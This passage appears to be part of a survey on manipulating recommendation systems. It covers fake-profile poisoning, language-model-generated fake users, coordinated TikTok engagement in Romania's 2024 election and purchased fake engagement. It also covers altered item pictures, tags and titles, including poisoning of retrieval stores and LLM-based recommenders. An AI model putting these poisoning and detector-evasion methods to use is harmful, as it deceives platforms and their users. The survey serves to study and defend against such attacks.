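Pairing the same two items in every fake profile leaves a pattern. A simple detector that looked at which items occur together ranked a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for RevAdv's fake users and 50 percent for guessing. Putting the pair in only 30 percent of the fake profiles lowered detection to 61 percent, but it also lowered the hit ratio from 0.74 to 0.40 percent. An older detector scored at most 22 percent because it usually rated fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones, so reversing its ranking would have exposed many of them.

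### Preparing for a different model

Profiles tuned to a surrogate may exploit quirks that the real system doesn't share. Sharpness-aware poisoning tries to prevent this by adding a third level to the problem:

minimise over F the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of A(θ* + δ).

A is the attack loss, which is low when the target item ranks high. δ is a change to the trained surrogate's parameters, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. In each round, the program trains the surrogate on the real and fake data, then shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most. It then adjusts the fake profiles to succeed against this altered surrogate. Xie and colleagues report that this increased computing time by only about 5 percent.

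They added the step to RevAdv and four newer attacks, and tested these on data from MovieLens (films), Gowalla (check-ins on a location-sharing network) and Amazon (books). The number of fake users was 1 percent of the number of genuine ones. The surrogate was again WRMF. A user counted as a hit if at least one of five target items appeared in their top 20. The table gives the hit ratios on MovieLens, where 1 percent was 60 fake users. BPR learns from pairs of items, and the last three models learn from the network of links between users and items.

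| Target model | No attack | Random attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 6.20% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 2.96% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.75% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 1.59% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

The added step raised RevAdv's hit ratio by about 30 percent on BPR and LightGCN but by only 5 percent on WRMF, which is the same kind of model as the surrogate. This is expected, since the step is meant to improve transfer. The random attack had almost no effect on any of these models, although it had a large effect on user-based filtering in Lam and Riedl's experiments.

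The attack was less effective on a bigger catalogue. The Amazon book data had 52,643 users and 91,599 items, so adding 1 percent fake users meant creating about 526 accounts. The strongest version of the attack raised the hit ratio under LightGCN from 0.158 to 0.207 percent, which is roughly 26 more people. The gain across the five models ranged from about 21 to 48 people, so the attacker needed more than ten fake accounts for each extra person reached.

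Unpopular items were harder to promote by this measure. Under WRMF, the improved RevAdv raised the hit ratio of popular films from 8.7 to 12.2 percent and that of unpopular films from 0.26 to 0.53 percent, although the unpopular films gained more proportionally. Lam and Riedl had found unpopular items easier to promote under user-based filtering. Xie and colleagues argue that unpopular items start further away from real users in models with learned embeddings.

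### Fake users played by a language model

The attacks above need data about the system's users. Gu and colleagues' attack, Agent4SR, uses a language model's general knowledge instead, so it doesn't involve solving the two-level problem. Given a target item's title and category, the model (GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024) describes the item and invents people who would like it, each with an age, an occupation and habits. It then checks that each person would want the item, and picks a varied set of them. Playing each person in turn, the model looks through batches of items, chooses some, and rates and reviews them. It keeps a record of earlier choices so that later ones are consistent.

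As part of the attack, the model writes fake users' reviews of other products so that they mention features those products share with the target. If the target is a large gaming screen, for example, a review of a game controller might praise its "deeply immersive" feel. A system that learns from review text may then associate the two products.

Gu and colleagues tested the attack on three small Amazon datasets, with fake users equal to 5 percent of the number of genuine users. They compared it only with rule-based attacks, an easier test than the other two papers used. On systems that use ratings alone, the top-10 hit ratios were as follows:

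| Data (genuine users) | Target model | Best rule-based attack | Language-model users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books (3,441) | Matrix factorisation | 18.86% | 18.91% |
| Car products (2,700) | Matrix factorisation | 3.20% | 6.18% |
| Pet supplies (880) | Matrix factorisation | 11.60% | 9.34% |
| Books | Neural version | 4.38% | 5.48% |
| Car products | Neural version | 1.42% | 2.25% |
| Pet supplies | Neural version | 15.75% | 18.85% |

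The language model won five of the six comparisons, one of them by a negligible margin. The paper gives no hit ratios for the unattacked systems, so it is unclear how much of each figure the attack caused.

Hit ratios were much lower on systems that also use reviews. The best result on the book data was 1.12 percent, against 0.74 percent for the best rule-based attack with generated reviews. Much of the effect came from the reviews. The hit ratio fell to 0.72 percent when random numbers replaced the review embeddings, and to 0.78 percent when the generated reviews did not mention features of the target.

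Two detectors, one trained on labelled examples and one not, did worse on these fake users than on any others. Both examined the ratings but not the text. The strongest reason to take the attack seriously is that it requires so little. Anyone who can read a product page can supply the title and category. A newer language model might also simulate users more convincingly, though the paper doesn't test this.

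### Does an attack on a surrogate work on the real system?

The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that fake users optimised against one academic model often affect other academic models trained on much the same data. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sees all the genuine interactions and lacks only the identity of the model. *IndirectAD* withholds half of the data, but both halves come from the same site and period. The paper warns that the attack could transfer less well with data from an unrelated site.

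Xie and colleagues also argue mathematically that if the real model's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, an attack that works throughout that neighbourhood will work on the real model too. Their experiments are better evidence than this proof, because its premise is hard to take literally. Two models can make identical recommendations with parameters that are far apart, since rotating all user and item embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged.

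A commercial system differs from these targets in ways that could change the result. It may use text, time of day and location as well as clicks, and an item in one model's top 20 might still drop out of the final ranking. The public datasets also leave out the hardest cases. To reduce noise, researchers typically remove users and items with few interactions (fewer than 15 in one case), which excludes newly released products.

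Offline retraining also makes these experiments simpler than a real attack. Researchers add all the fake data at once, train the model once and count how often it recommends the promoted item. On a live service, the fake accounts have to act over days or weeks, the model may update throughout, and genuine users respond to what they see. If they ignore the promoted item, the system learns to stop recommending it, whereas purchases reinforce the promotion. None of the three recent papers measures either effect.

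*IndirectAD* acknowledges that its results don't account for the cost of opening accounts or for bot and fraud detection. Nobody has shown that 500 fake users among a million have the same effect as five among 10,000, although the percentage is the same, and 500 accounts acting together give a detector much more to find. A real attacker, however, can watch the results and try again, which these experiments don't allow. The experiments establish a weakness in the algorithms, but they are much weaker evidence of what an attack on a commercial service would achieve.

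### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated data. One version shifts the user and item embeddings in the most harmful direction during training and trains the model to rank well despite the shift. In another, the defender adds its own fake users, which make the model more robust. Xie and colleagues tested both kinds on MovieLens, along with a filter that removes suspected fake users before training. The table gives top-10 hit ratios for the target items, where a lower ratio is better for the operator.

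| Attack and target model | No defence | Suspects removed | Defender's own fake users | Shifted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv on BPR | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| RevAdv with the added step on BPR | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| RevAdv on LightGCN | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| RevAdv with the added step on LightGCN | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Every defence helped a little, but even against the best one, the new attack was still stronger than RevAdv was against an undefended model. The paper doesn't report how the defences affected the accuracy of ordinary recommendations, so an operator can't tell whether they are worth using. They do require more computing, because finding the harmful shift takes at least one extra gradient calculation per training step.

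Down-weighting is a gentler alternative to deleting suspected fake users. The system estimates how likely each user is to be fake and gives doubtful users less influence on the model. In the earlier user-based filtering example, five fake users raised a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3.33. If the system cut their weight to a quarter, the prediction would be (10 × 0.5 × 2 + 5 × 0.2 × 5) / (10 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2) = 2.5. But genuine fans of the film could lose influence in the same way. The weights also depend on how accurately the system detects fake users. In a plot of user embeddings, Xie and colleagues found that RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, while those from their own method were scattered among real users.

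A certificate gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on identifying fake users. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains many small recommendation models, each on a random sample of users. By default, each model votes for one item for every user in its sample, and the system recommends the ten items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none, so the attacker can't influence those models' votes.

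For a given number m of fake users, the method calculates a number r for each genuine user. At least r of the user's original ten recommendations will stay on the list whatever the fake users do, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. The calculation can also use the items that a person liked in held-back test data, so that an r of 3 guarantees that at least three of the ten recommendations are among those items. Because the software estimates the votes from a finite number of models, it allows a 0.1 percent chance that any user's r is wrong.

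The loss of accuracy was small. With an item-based algorithm on the larger of two main MovieLens datasets, the share of good recommendations in the top ten fell from 27.0 to 26.3 percent, and with BPR it rose from 32.4 to 36.3 percent. The method needs a lot of computing, since the default setting requires training 100,000 models. For a dataset of ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 because each model took longer to train.

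The guarantee covers only small attacks. On the larger of the two main datasets, each model learns from a sample of 500 of the 6,040 users. A single fake user appears in about 8 percent of the samples. With eight fake users, or 0.13 percent of the user base, about half of the samples contain at least one. With 60, the 1 percent that Xie and colleagues used, over 99 percent would contain at least one, and no useful guarantee would be possible. With smaller samples, the guarantee covers more fake users, but the recommendations are less accurate.

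Even a valid certificate may not stop a seller from promoting an item. It limits how many good recommendations an attack can remove, but a seller needs only one place in each user's list. If r is 9 out of 10, the remaining place could go to the target item for every user on the site. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many people see a promoted item. The calculation also assumes that the existing data is clean, so it protects against the next m fake users but treats any who have already joined as genuine.

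## Coordinated accounts on live platforms

In coordinated engagement, many accounts act together so that a ranking system detects a trend and shows the promoted material to more people. As in a fake-profile attack, the aim is to simulate widespread interest. But the accounts may belong to real people, paid or volunteer, and they generate comments, views, shares and hashtags instead of invented rating histories. Genuine users also react to the changing ranking during the campaign, which the laboratory experiments leave out.

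A recommendation system's response to fake signals can matter more than the signals themselves. In a simplified example, a video service shows a new video to a wider audience if at least 5 percent of its viewers comment. (Real services combine many signals.) If 30 of the first 1,000 genuine viewers comment, the rate is 3 percent and the service does not show the video more widely. If 30 coordinated accounts also watch and comment, the rate rises to 60 out of 1,030, or 5.8 percent, and the service shows the video to another 100,000 people. If these viewers also comment at a rate of 3 percent, an investigator who looked afterward would find 30 coordinated comments among about 3,000 genuine ones and might conclude that the coordinated comments had made no difference.

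### Early evidence from live services

Some shops and video sites count how often people visit two items together, and use these counts to list on each item's page what else its viewers viewed. An attacker can make fake visits to both a popular item and the item they want to promote until the promoted item appears on the popular item's page. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, calculated how to divide a limited number of fake visits among items for the greatest effect. They tested the attack on artificial data and on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and found that it could work on real services. Few academic attacks have been tested so realistically, but these companies have had nine years to change their systems.

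*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) monitored private Facebook groups in which sellers recruited people to review their products on Amazon, and tracked about 1,500 of those products. A reviewer would typically buy the product, give it five stars and get the money back from the seller, so the false review came from a real account with a real purchase.

Ratings and review numbers rose while sellers were recruiting, but the gains were short-lived. After the recruiting stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average. The researchers used a temporary crackdown by Amazon to compare products with and without the purchased reviews, and found that the reviews had a large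 effect on sales. Recommendation systems learn from purchases, so the extra sales could also have improved the products' rankings, though the study did not measure recommendations.

### Romania's presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with nearly 23 percent of the vote. Polls had put him below 1 percent four weeks earlier and at 10.6 percent in the last days. He had declared no campaign budget and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which has nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million people. On December 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.

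These figures come from *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a study by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online. The study's description of the TikTok campaign draws mainly on outside sources, including declassified Romanian intelligence notes, press investigations and TikTok's disclosures.

According to the Romanian intelligence services, nearly 25,000 accounts supporting Georgescu became especially active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but did very little until November 11, 2024. The services reported that the accounts connected from separate internet addresses, which made them harder to link to each other.

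Organisers handed out finished videos and instructions through Telegram and Discord channels, some set up as early as September 2022. They asked supporters to edit the videos before posting, because TikTok does not promote copied material in its main feed. They also asked supporters to leave favourable comments under popular posts, particularly those of rival candidates.

Comments can put a candidate's name in front of people who came to watch something else, and they may also influence the ranking. VIGINUM cites an analysis by the Center for AI & Digital Humanism, a non-governmental organisation, which found that masses of positive comments linking Georgescu's name to certain keywords helped to push videos about him up the recommendations. The timing fits this finding, but TikTok, unlike X, had not opened its ranking code to inspection, so outside analysts had to infer the effect of the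 comments they saw.

The organisers also used more than 100 influencers, with over 8 million active followers in total, who did not realise what the campaign was for. Two organisations hired them through a Romanian marketing platform to encourage people to vote and to describe an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with messages presenting Georgescu as that person. Romania's interior ministry reported a rate of about 390 lei (€78) for an influencer with 20,000 followers, and said the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

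The hashtag with Georgescu's name received more than 73.2 million views in seven days, or about eight for each Romanian TikTok user. The number of people reached is unknown, because some users would have seen many of these videos and others none, and views can also come from abroad or from fake accounts.

### TikTok's figures

TikTok (2024) reported, in a statement it updated until January 2025, that it had removed a network of 78 accounts run from Romania, with 1,781 followers in total. It described this network as the only one it had found that focused on promoting Georgescu.

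It also found a much larger network, run from Turkey, which mainly promoted the nationalist party AUR and supported Georgescu "to a smaller extent". TikTok first reported 4,453 accounts in this network and later banned another 22,764, for a total of 27,217 (VIGINUM gives 27,199). The accounts averaged about three followers and posted comments instead of videos. With so few followers, their own videos would have reached almost nobody, while a comment under a popular video could reach that video's whole audience. Somebody had paid a commercial supplier of fake engagement to post the comments, but TikTok did not know who.

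Fake accounts also helped other candidates. TikTok removed 12 accounts promoting Mircea Geoană, 21 promoting Nicolae Ciucă and his party, and 68 run from Moldova that promoted the Social Democrats. All these networks were tiny, so they are weak evidence about the rival campaigns as a whole.

TikTok's totals for Romania are far larger. VSquare added up the company's statements for September to December 2024 and found that TikTok had blocked or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes, deleted 13.3 million fake followers and stopped the creation of 549,000 spam accounts. These totals aren't limited to activity about the election, and they don't show how much fake activity TikTok missed.

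### What is established and what is disputed

The evidence of coordination is strong. Investigators found the channels with the instructions, TikTok removed several networks, and VIGINUM reports that the company told the Romanian authorities that the activity was the work of "coordinated volunteers".

The network of 25,000 accounts is less certain. TikTok told the European Commission on December 7, 2024 that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of such a network linked to Georgescu's campaign. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a staff report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee that strongly criticises European regulation, quotes this statement. TikTok later disclosed the network of 27,217 accounts, which is similar in size but mainly promoted AUR, so the disclosure doesn't confirm the intelligence services' claim.

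Nobody has established who ordered the campaign either. The Romanian authorities suggested a foreign state was involved, and Albert (2024) writes in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* that the declassified findings pointed to Russia. The House Judiciary Committee cites later press reports, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that another Romanian party had funded the alleged Russian campaign. Both accounts could be partly right, because the paid influencers, the volunteers and the commenting accounts may have had different backers.

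It is also unclear how far the campaign changed TikTok's ranking. The advocacy group Global Witness tested the "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. But as Albert points out, the test couldn't separate the effect of manipulation from the behaviour of ordinary users. A feed that learns from engagement would favour a candidate many real people wanted to watch. Separating the two would require recalculating the ranking without the coordinated accounts, and even that wouldn't account for the genuine users those accounts had attracted.

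The effect on votes is harder still to measure. VIGINUM cautions that a candidate's heavy presence online is not enough to explain why people voted for him. Some viewers would have voted for Georgescu anyway, and others would have disliked the videos. The court decided whether the result stood under Romanian law, but it did not measure how many people changed their minds.

The European Commission opened a case against TikTok on December 17, 2024, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) describes the suspected breach as a failure to assess and reduce risks to elections. The case covers manipulation of the recommendation system as well as TikTok's rules on political advertising and paid political content.

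That case was still open nearly two years later. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on October 8, 2026, that the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence. He added that other European elections might provide more evidence about how platforms behave. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Commission issued three preliminary findings against TikTok between February and November 2026, but none concerned the Romanian election.

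### What fake engagement costs

Researchers can measure part of the problem directly by buying fake engagement for their own posts. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run such experiments since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and bought engagement for them. It received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 fake accounts as the source.

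The study gives the price as €252, but it uses the same figure for a separate test with advertisements, so the exact cost is uncertain. It was low, though, since the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230. VSquare reports similarly low TikTok prices of €236 for 100,000 likes and just over €1,700 for 100,000 followers.

The table gives the results by platform. In the advertising test, the researchers ordered fake comments on their own paid advertisements, and the last column shows how much of the order had arrived after three days.

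| Platform | Price of one fake account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks | Fake comments delivered on advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 21% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 16% | 340% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 17% or 32% | 0% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 57% | 25% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 30% | Not tested |
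| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44% | 21% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 0% | Not tested |

TikTok has two figures for engagement because the study's text and its table disagree.

On average, the platforms removed 50.4 percent of the fake accounts, compared with 13 percent in the 2024 experiment. But deleting an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it generated. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the accounts but left 70 percent of the engagement in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. A platform that reports only how many accounts it has deleted may therefore make its response to manipulation look more effective than it was.

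Account prices are a poor predictor of what a campaign costs. Accounts on X were among the cheapest, yet X was the most expensive platform for a standard package of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. Even so, €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

Speed also matters because a trend may last only a few days. About 76.5 percent of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours, down from 96 percent the year before. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as a sign of better detection. Most of the engagement still arrived well before the four-week check, so even if a platform had removed it by then, the video could already have spread.

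Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of the sample. TikTok was the only company to discuss the results with the researchers. It removed the fake engagement from the posts they sent it, but not from their other posts.

These results show that fake engagement is cheap to buy and often stays on the platform. The experiment did not test whether the purchases led the platforms to recommend the posts to more people, and a platform can display a fake like but ignore it when ranking posts. The posts were also non-political, and platforms might be more vigilant during an election.

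### Supporters who coordinate

Activity that closely resembles fake engagement continued in Romania after the election. In *The government crisis and manipulation on TikTok*, Voinea, Hassan and Adamescu (2026) studied viral political videos on Romanian TikTok while the government was collapsing. Between April 1 and May 11, 2026, the videos received 101.9 million views and 68,400 comments, and 52 percent of the comments belonged to groups of duplicates. Of about 268,000 followers examined across 49 accounts that posted such videos, 53.1 percent had never posted a video.

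None of this proves that the accounts were fake, since many real people watch videos without posting any, and real supporters repeat slogans. The most common text comment, "Călin Georgescu President", appeared 17,268 times from 9,399 users, an average of fewer than two times each, which is about what genuine enthusiasts might post. The posting times are harder to explain, because several groups of accounts kept almost the same daily schedule for five months, and one pair posted within 30 minutes of each other in 44 percent of cases. This points to a shared operator or shared software, though a small group of committed volunteers might manage it too.

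Duplicate comments will probably become less useful as evidence. The analysis firm Cyabra, whose findings appear in the NATO centre's study, describes newer fake accounts that use AI-generated text to join conversations instead of repeating a message. A detector that looks for copied comments could miss these accounts and flag real supporters who repeat a slogan. Voinea and colleagues call for a clear distinction between citizens who coordinate to support a politician and campaigns that use false accounts.

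Research on algorithmic collective action is the study of groups of users who agree to change their own data to influence a model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who try to promote a little-known artist by each adding one of the artist's songs to one of their existing playlists. They used a recommendation model that a music service had released.

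The song's position in the playlist mattered because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. In one strategy, fans put the artist's song directly after a song that appears in few playlists. The model has few other examples of what should come next, so a handful of fans can teach it the connection. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song recommended tens of times as often as songs that appeared about equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

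Whether this is manipulation depends on the fans' purpose, as it does when fans stream a song together. Fans who add the song where they want to hear it give the system accurate evidence of their taste, even if they all do so on the same day. Choosing the position for its effect on the model is manipulation, because the order no longer reflects how they want to listen. It is a mild form, however, and leaves other listeners' recommendations nearly as useful as before.

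Acting openly doesn't change this result, because openness concerns whether the fans deceive other people. TikTok's definition of covert influence operations, which VIGINUM quotes, covers networks that mislead either people or the company's systems. Some of Georgescu's volunteers were real supporters, but the instructions to make copied videos pass as original were an attempt to mislead the system. A platform that checked only whether each account belonged to a real person would not have flagged these supporters.

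### Harm from the feed's own design

A recommendation system can also do harm when nobody is manipulating it. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission published a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, which can lead to a long series of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

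*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators examined about 20,000 videos and consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were examining the effect of repetition. They judged TikTok's remedies ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The finding is not final, and TikTok can still challenge the evidence. The company had rejected an earlier finding, issued in February, on features such as endless scrolling. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called that earlier finding "categorically false and entirely meritless".

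This is not manipulation as defined here, because the user's viewing is genuine, no outsider has supplied false input, and the feed responds to engagement as TikTok designed it to. Deleting every fake account would therefore not reduce the problem.

One of the Commission's proposed remedies could nevertheless affect coordinated engagement. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on indirect signals such as how long they watch. If a user asks for cookery videos, coordinated comments on political videos should then have less influence on that user's feed, although the same accounts could still try to influence which cookery videos appear first.

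## Altered item descriptions and pictures

A seller can manipulate a recommendation system without fake users or paid supporters by altering an item's title, description, tags or pictures. Large sites let sellers and creators supply these because the sites can't easily photograph and describe millions of products. A detector that looks for suspicious accounts will find little, since the seller needs only their own account.

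### How a system places a new item

Collaborative filtering can't place an item that nobody has chosen yet (the cold-start problem). Systems that use content solve this by learning how an item's picture or text relates to people's taste. A ready-made model turns the picture or text into a list of numbers, and a smaller network, trained on items that people have already chosen, turns those numbers into the item's embedding. If buyers of walking sandals have tended to choose items whose pictures show thick soles, a new thick-soled sandal gets a high score for those buyers from its first day.

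VBPR, a visual recommender that several attack papers use as a target, calculates a user's score for an item as

score = general terms + γᵤ · γᵢ + θᵤ · (E fᵢ).

Here γᵤ and γᵢ are the user and item embeddings learned from behaviour, and fᵢ is the list of numbers extracted from the picture. E is a learned matrix that extracts the visual features that matter to shoppers, and θᵤ represents the user's visual taste. A new item has no behaviour from which to learn γᵢ, so its picture has much more influence on its score. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, point out that a site could forbid sellers from changing pictures once an item attracts customers, which would make the launch the seller's main chance to attack.

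### Pictures moved towards a best-seller

Liu and Larson describe an attacker who picks a best-selling "hook" item and makes small, calculated changes to their own item's picture until its embedding resembles the hook's. The attacker needs to know which image model the site uses, but many sites use public ones.

In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020), Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues attacked VBPR and a similar system using Amazon data on clothing (127,055 users and 455,412 items) and electronics. Their attacker knew the image model but not the recommender, and uploaded 640 slightly different versions of a picture to see how each affected the item's rank. To target a particular user, the attacker also opened one account with a copy of that user's history.

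In tests on 100 random user-item pairs, the item reached the user's top 20 under VBPR in 53 percent of cases for clothing and 27 percent for electronics. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, the figures were 91 and 60 percent. Pictures had improved VBPR's accuracy on electronics by only 2 percent, so even an input that adds little accuracy can be worth attacking. Targeting the general population was much harder, where an attacker who saw only the top 1 percent of the ranking got the clothing item to about 1.6 percent of users. Copying the most popular item's picture moved items up thousands of places on average but almost never into the top of a list.

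Newer evidence suggests that such delicate changes may not survive an upload. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, simulated a short-video platform that compresses, rescales and crops every upload. An attack on the pixels put new videos in the top 500 for 91.5 percent of the intended audience before this processing, but only 0.6 percent after it. Liu and Larson found earlier that compression did not remove the danger, so the outcome may depend on how heavily a site processes pictures and whether the attacker has prepared for it.

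Visible edits survived much better. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that adds captions, stickers and hashtags to a video, recolours or crops its cover, and keeps the changes that raise its rank most. They tested it on MicroLens, a dataset of 100,000 users and 19,738 videos, by promoting 300 new videos to audiences with unrelated interests. In the main test, the edits moved a video up about 6,300 places, or 32 percent of the catalogue, and the share of the audience with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5 to 15.2 percent. Most of those people would still not have seen it, since few people scroll through 500 videos.

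The program still produced 25.7 of the 32 points when it used random words. So the edits worked mainly because the model scores certain visible changes too highly, and much less because the captions matched the audience's interests.

### Tags and descriptions in a retrieval store

Some recommenders built on language models work in two steps. They retrieve items whose stored text has an embedding close to the user's, then give that text to a language model, which ranks the items. A seller who alters the stored record can influence both steps. (Assistants that read the open web have a similar weakness, but there the attacker doesn't need access to a catalogue.)

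Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, tried to promote rarely chosen films and demote popular ones by changing only their tags. They used a small MovieLens dataset of 365 users and 3,079 films, with embeddings from OpenAI. The attack scores each possible tag as

log(tag's frequency in the opposite group / its frequency in the film's own group) × similarity between tag and film.

Suppose a tag accounts for 4 percent of the tags on rarely chosen films and 1 percent of those on popular ones. If an attacker wants to demote a popular film whose similarity to the tag is 0.5, the tag's score is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69. Multiplying by the similarity stops the attacker from choosing a tag that obviously doesn't belong.

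The table gives the results of altering one tag per film, measured after the language model ranked the films. The hit ratio here is the share of tests in which the top ten included a film the user had chosen. For the enriched data, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of every film, and software extracted new tags from the descriptions.

| Films and attacker's aim | Data | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after |
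|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, to demote | Original | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| Popular, to demote | Enriched | 35.9% | 17.2% |
| Rarely chosen, to promote | Original | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Rarely chosen, to promote | Enriched | 9.1% | 3.0% |

The attack demoted popular films but failed to promote rare ones, which ended up lower than before. Nazary and colleagues conclude that popular items are easier to manipulate. But they only demoted popular films and only promoted rare ones, so the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the films' popularity or the direction of the attack. The number of tests is also small. The percentages fit 192 tests for popular films and 66 for rare ones, in which case the popular films' drop from 27.1 to 25.5 percent is only three tests. When tags were chosen from one pool for the whole catalogue, instead of from films similar to each target, the attack on the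 original data raised the popular films' hit ratio to between 35.9 and 40.6 percent instead of lowering it.

A follow-up experiment doesn't confirm that popular films are easy to demote. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) told a language model to change about 10 percent of a film's description by adding emotive words, borrowing phrases from similar films in the opposite popularity group, or both. The paper concludes that these edits can effectively promote and demote films, but its table of average ranks gives much weaker support for this. With OpenAI's model, attempts to promote films improved the average rank in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 7.0 to 4.7. With an open embedding model, they did so in only one of nine. Attempts to demote films worsened the average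 rank in only two of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.15 of a place.

### Titles rewritten for an unknown prompt

Other systems list a user's past items in a prompt and ask a language model to predict the next one. The operator keeps the instructions in that prompt secret. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called PUDA that doesn't require the attacker to know those instructions.

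First, GPT-4o uses some users' histories to guess what instructions could have produced the next item in each. The program tests these guesses on a surrogate model, then combines and varies the best ones until they stop improving. The surrogate is trained on 20 percent of the real interactions and the target system's answers to a limited number of queries. GPT-4o then rewrites the item's title in the style of titles that the surrogate often recommends, keeping the meaning close to the original. Finally, the attacker adds fake users equal in number to 2 percent of the genuine ones, so the attack requires more than changing the seller's own content.

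The target language model had three billion parameters, and the surrogate had one billion. Zhao and colleagues promoted five very unpopular items in each of three datasets and compared PUDA with four methods that alter words, spelling or punctuation. The table shows top-50 hit ratios, including the best that any of the four methods achieved, with or without fake users.

| Data (users) | No attack | Best other method | PUDA |
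|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products (40,226) | 0.032% | 0.045% | 0.093% |
| Goodreads books (6,031) | 0% | 0.066% | 0.066% |
| Steam games (29,876) | 0.084% | 0.147% | 0.164% |

The absolute effect is tiny. In the beauty data, the attacker needed about 800 fake accounts to raise the top-10 hit ratio from 0.0105 to 0.0405 percent, or about 12 more people if the figure covers all users. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation into titles worked just as well without fake accounts. The experiment shows that keeping the prompt secret doesn't prevent manipulation, but it doesn't show that this attack would be worth the effort.

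### Text and picture altered together

If a recommender reads both an item's text and its picture, changing only one can have less effect because the other is unaltered. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes both in the same direction. It averages the embeddings of best-sellers in the target item's category and moves the item toward that average, alternately altering the parts of the picture and the words that most influence the combined embedding. It rejects wording that no longer fits the picture.

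The altered material enters the training data as reviews and pictures from 0.1 percent of users. The attacker also changes these users' histories, so this attack too requires more access than a seller has. The main target was VIP5, which combines a language model with an image model. The table compares the attack's top-20 hit ratios with those of the best of ten other attacks, for two sizes of the language model. The target items had a hit ratio of zero before the attacks.

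| Amazon data | Smaller model: best other attack | Smaller model: VenomRec | Larger model: best other attack | Larger model: VenomRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 13.3% | 71.7% | 28.6% | 48.5% |
| Sports | 16.5% | 58.4% | 38.2% | 55.8% |
| Toys | 32.0% | 86.7% | 95.4% | 96.5% |

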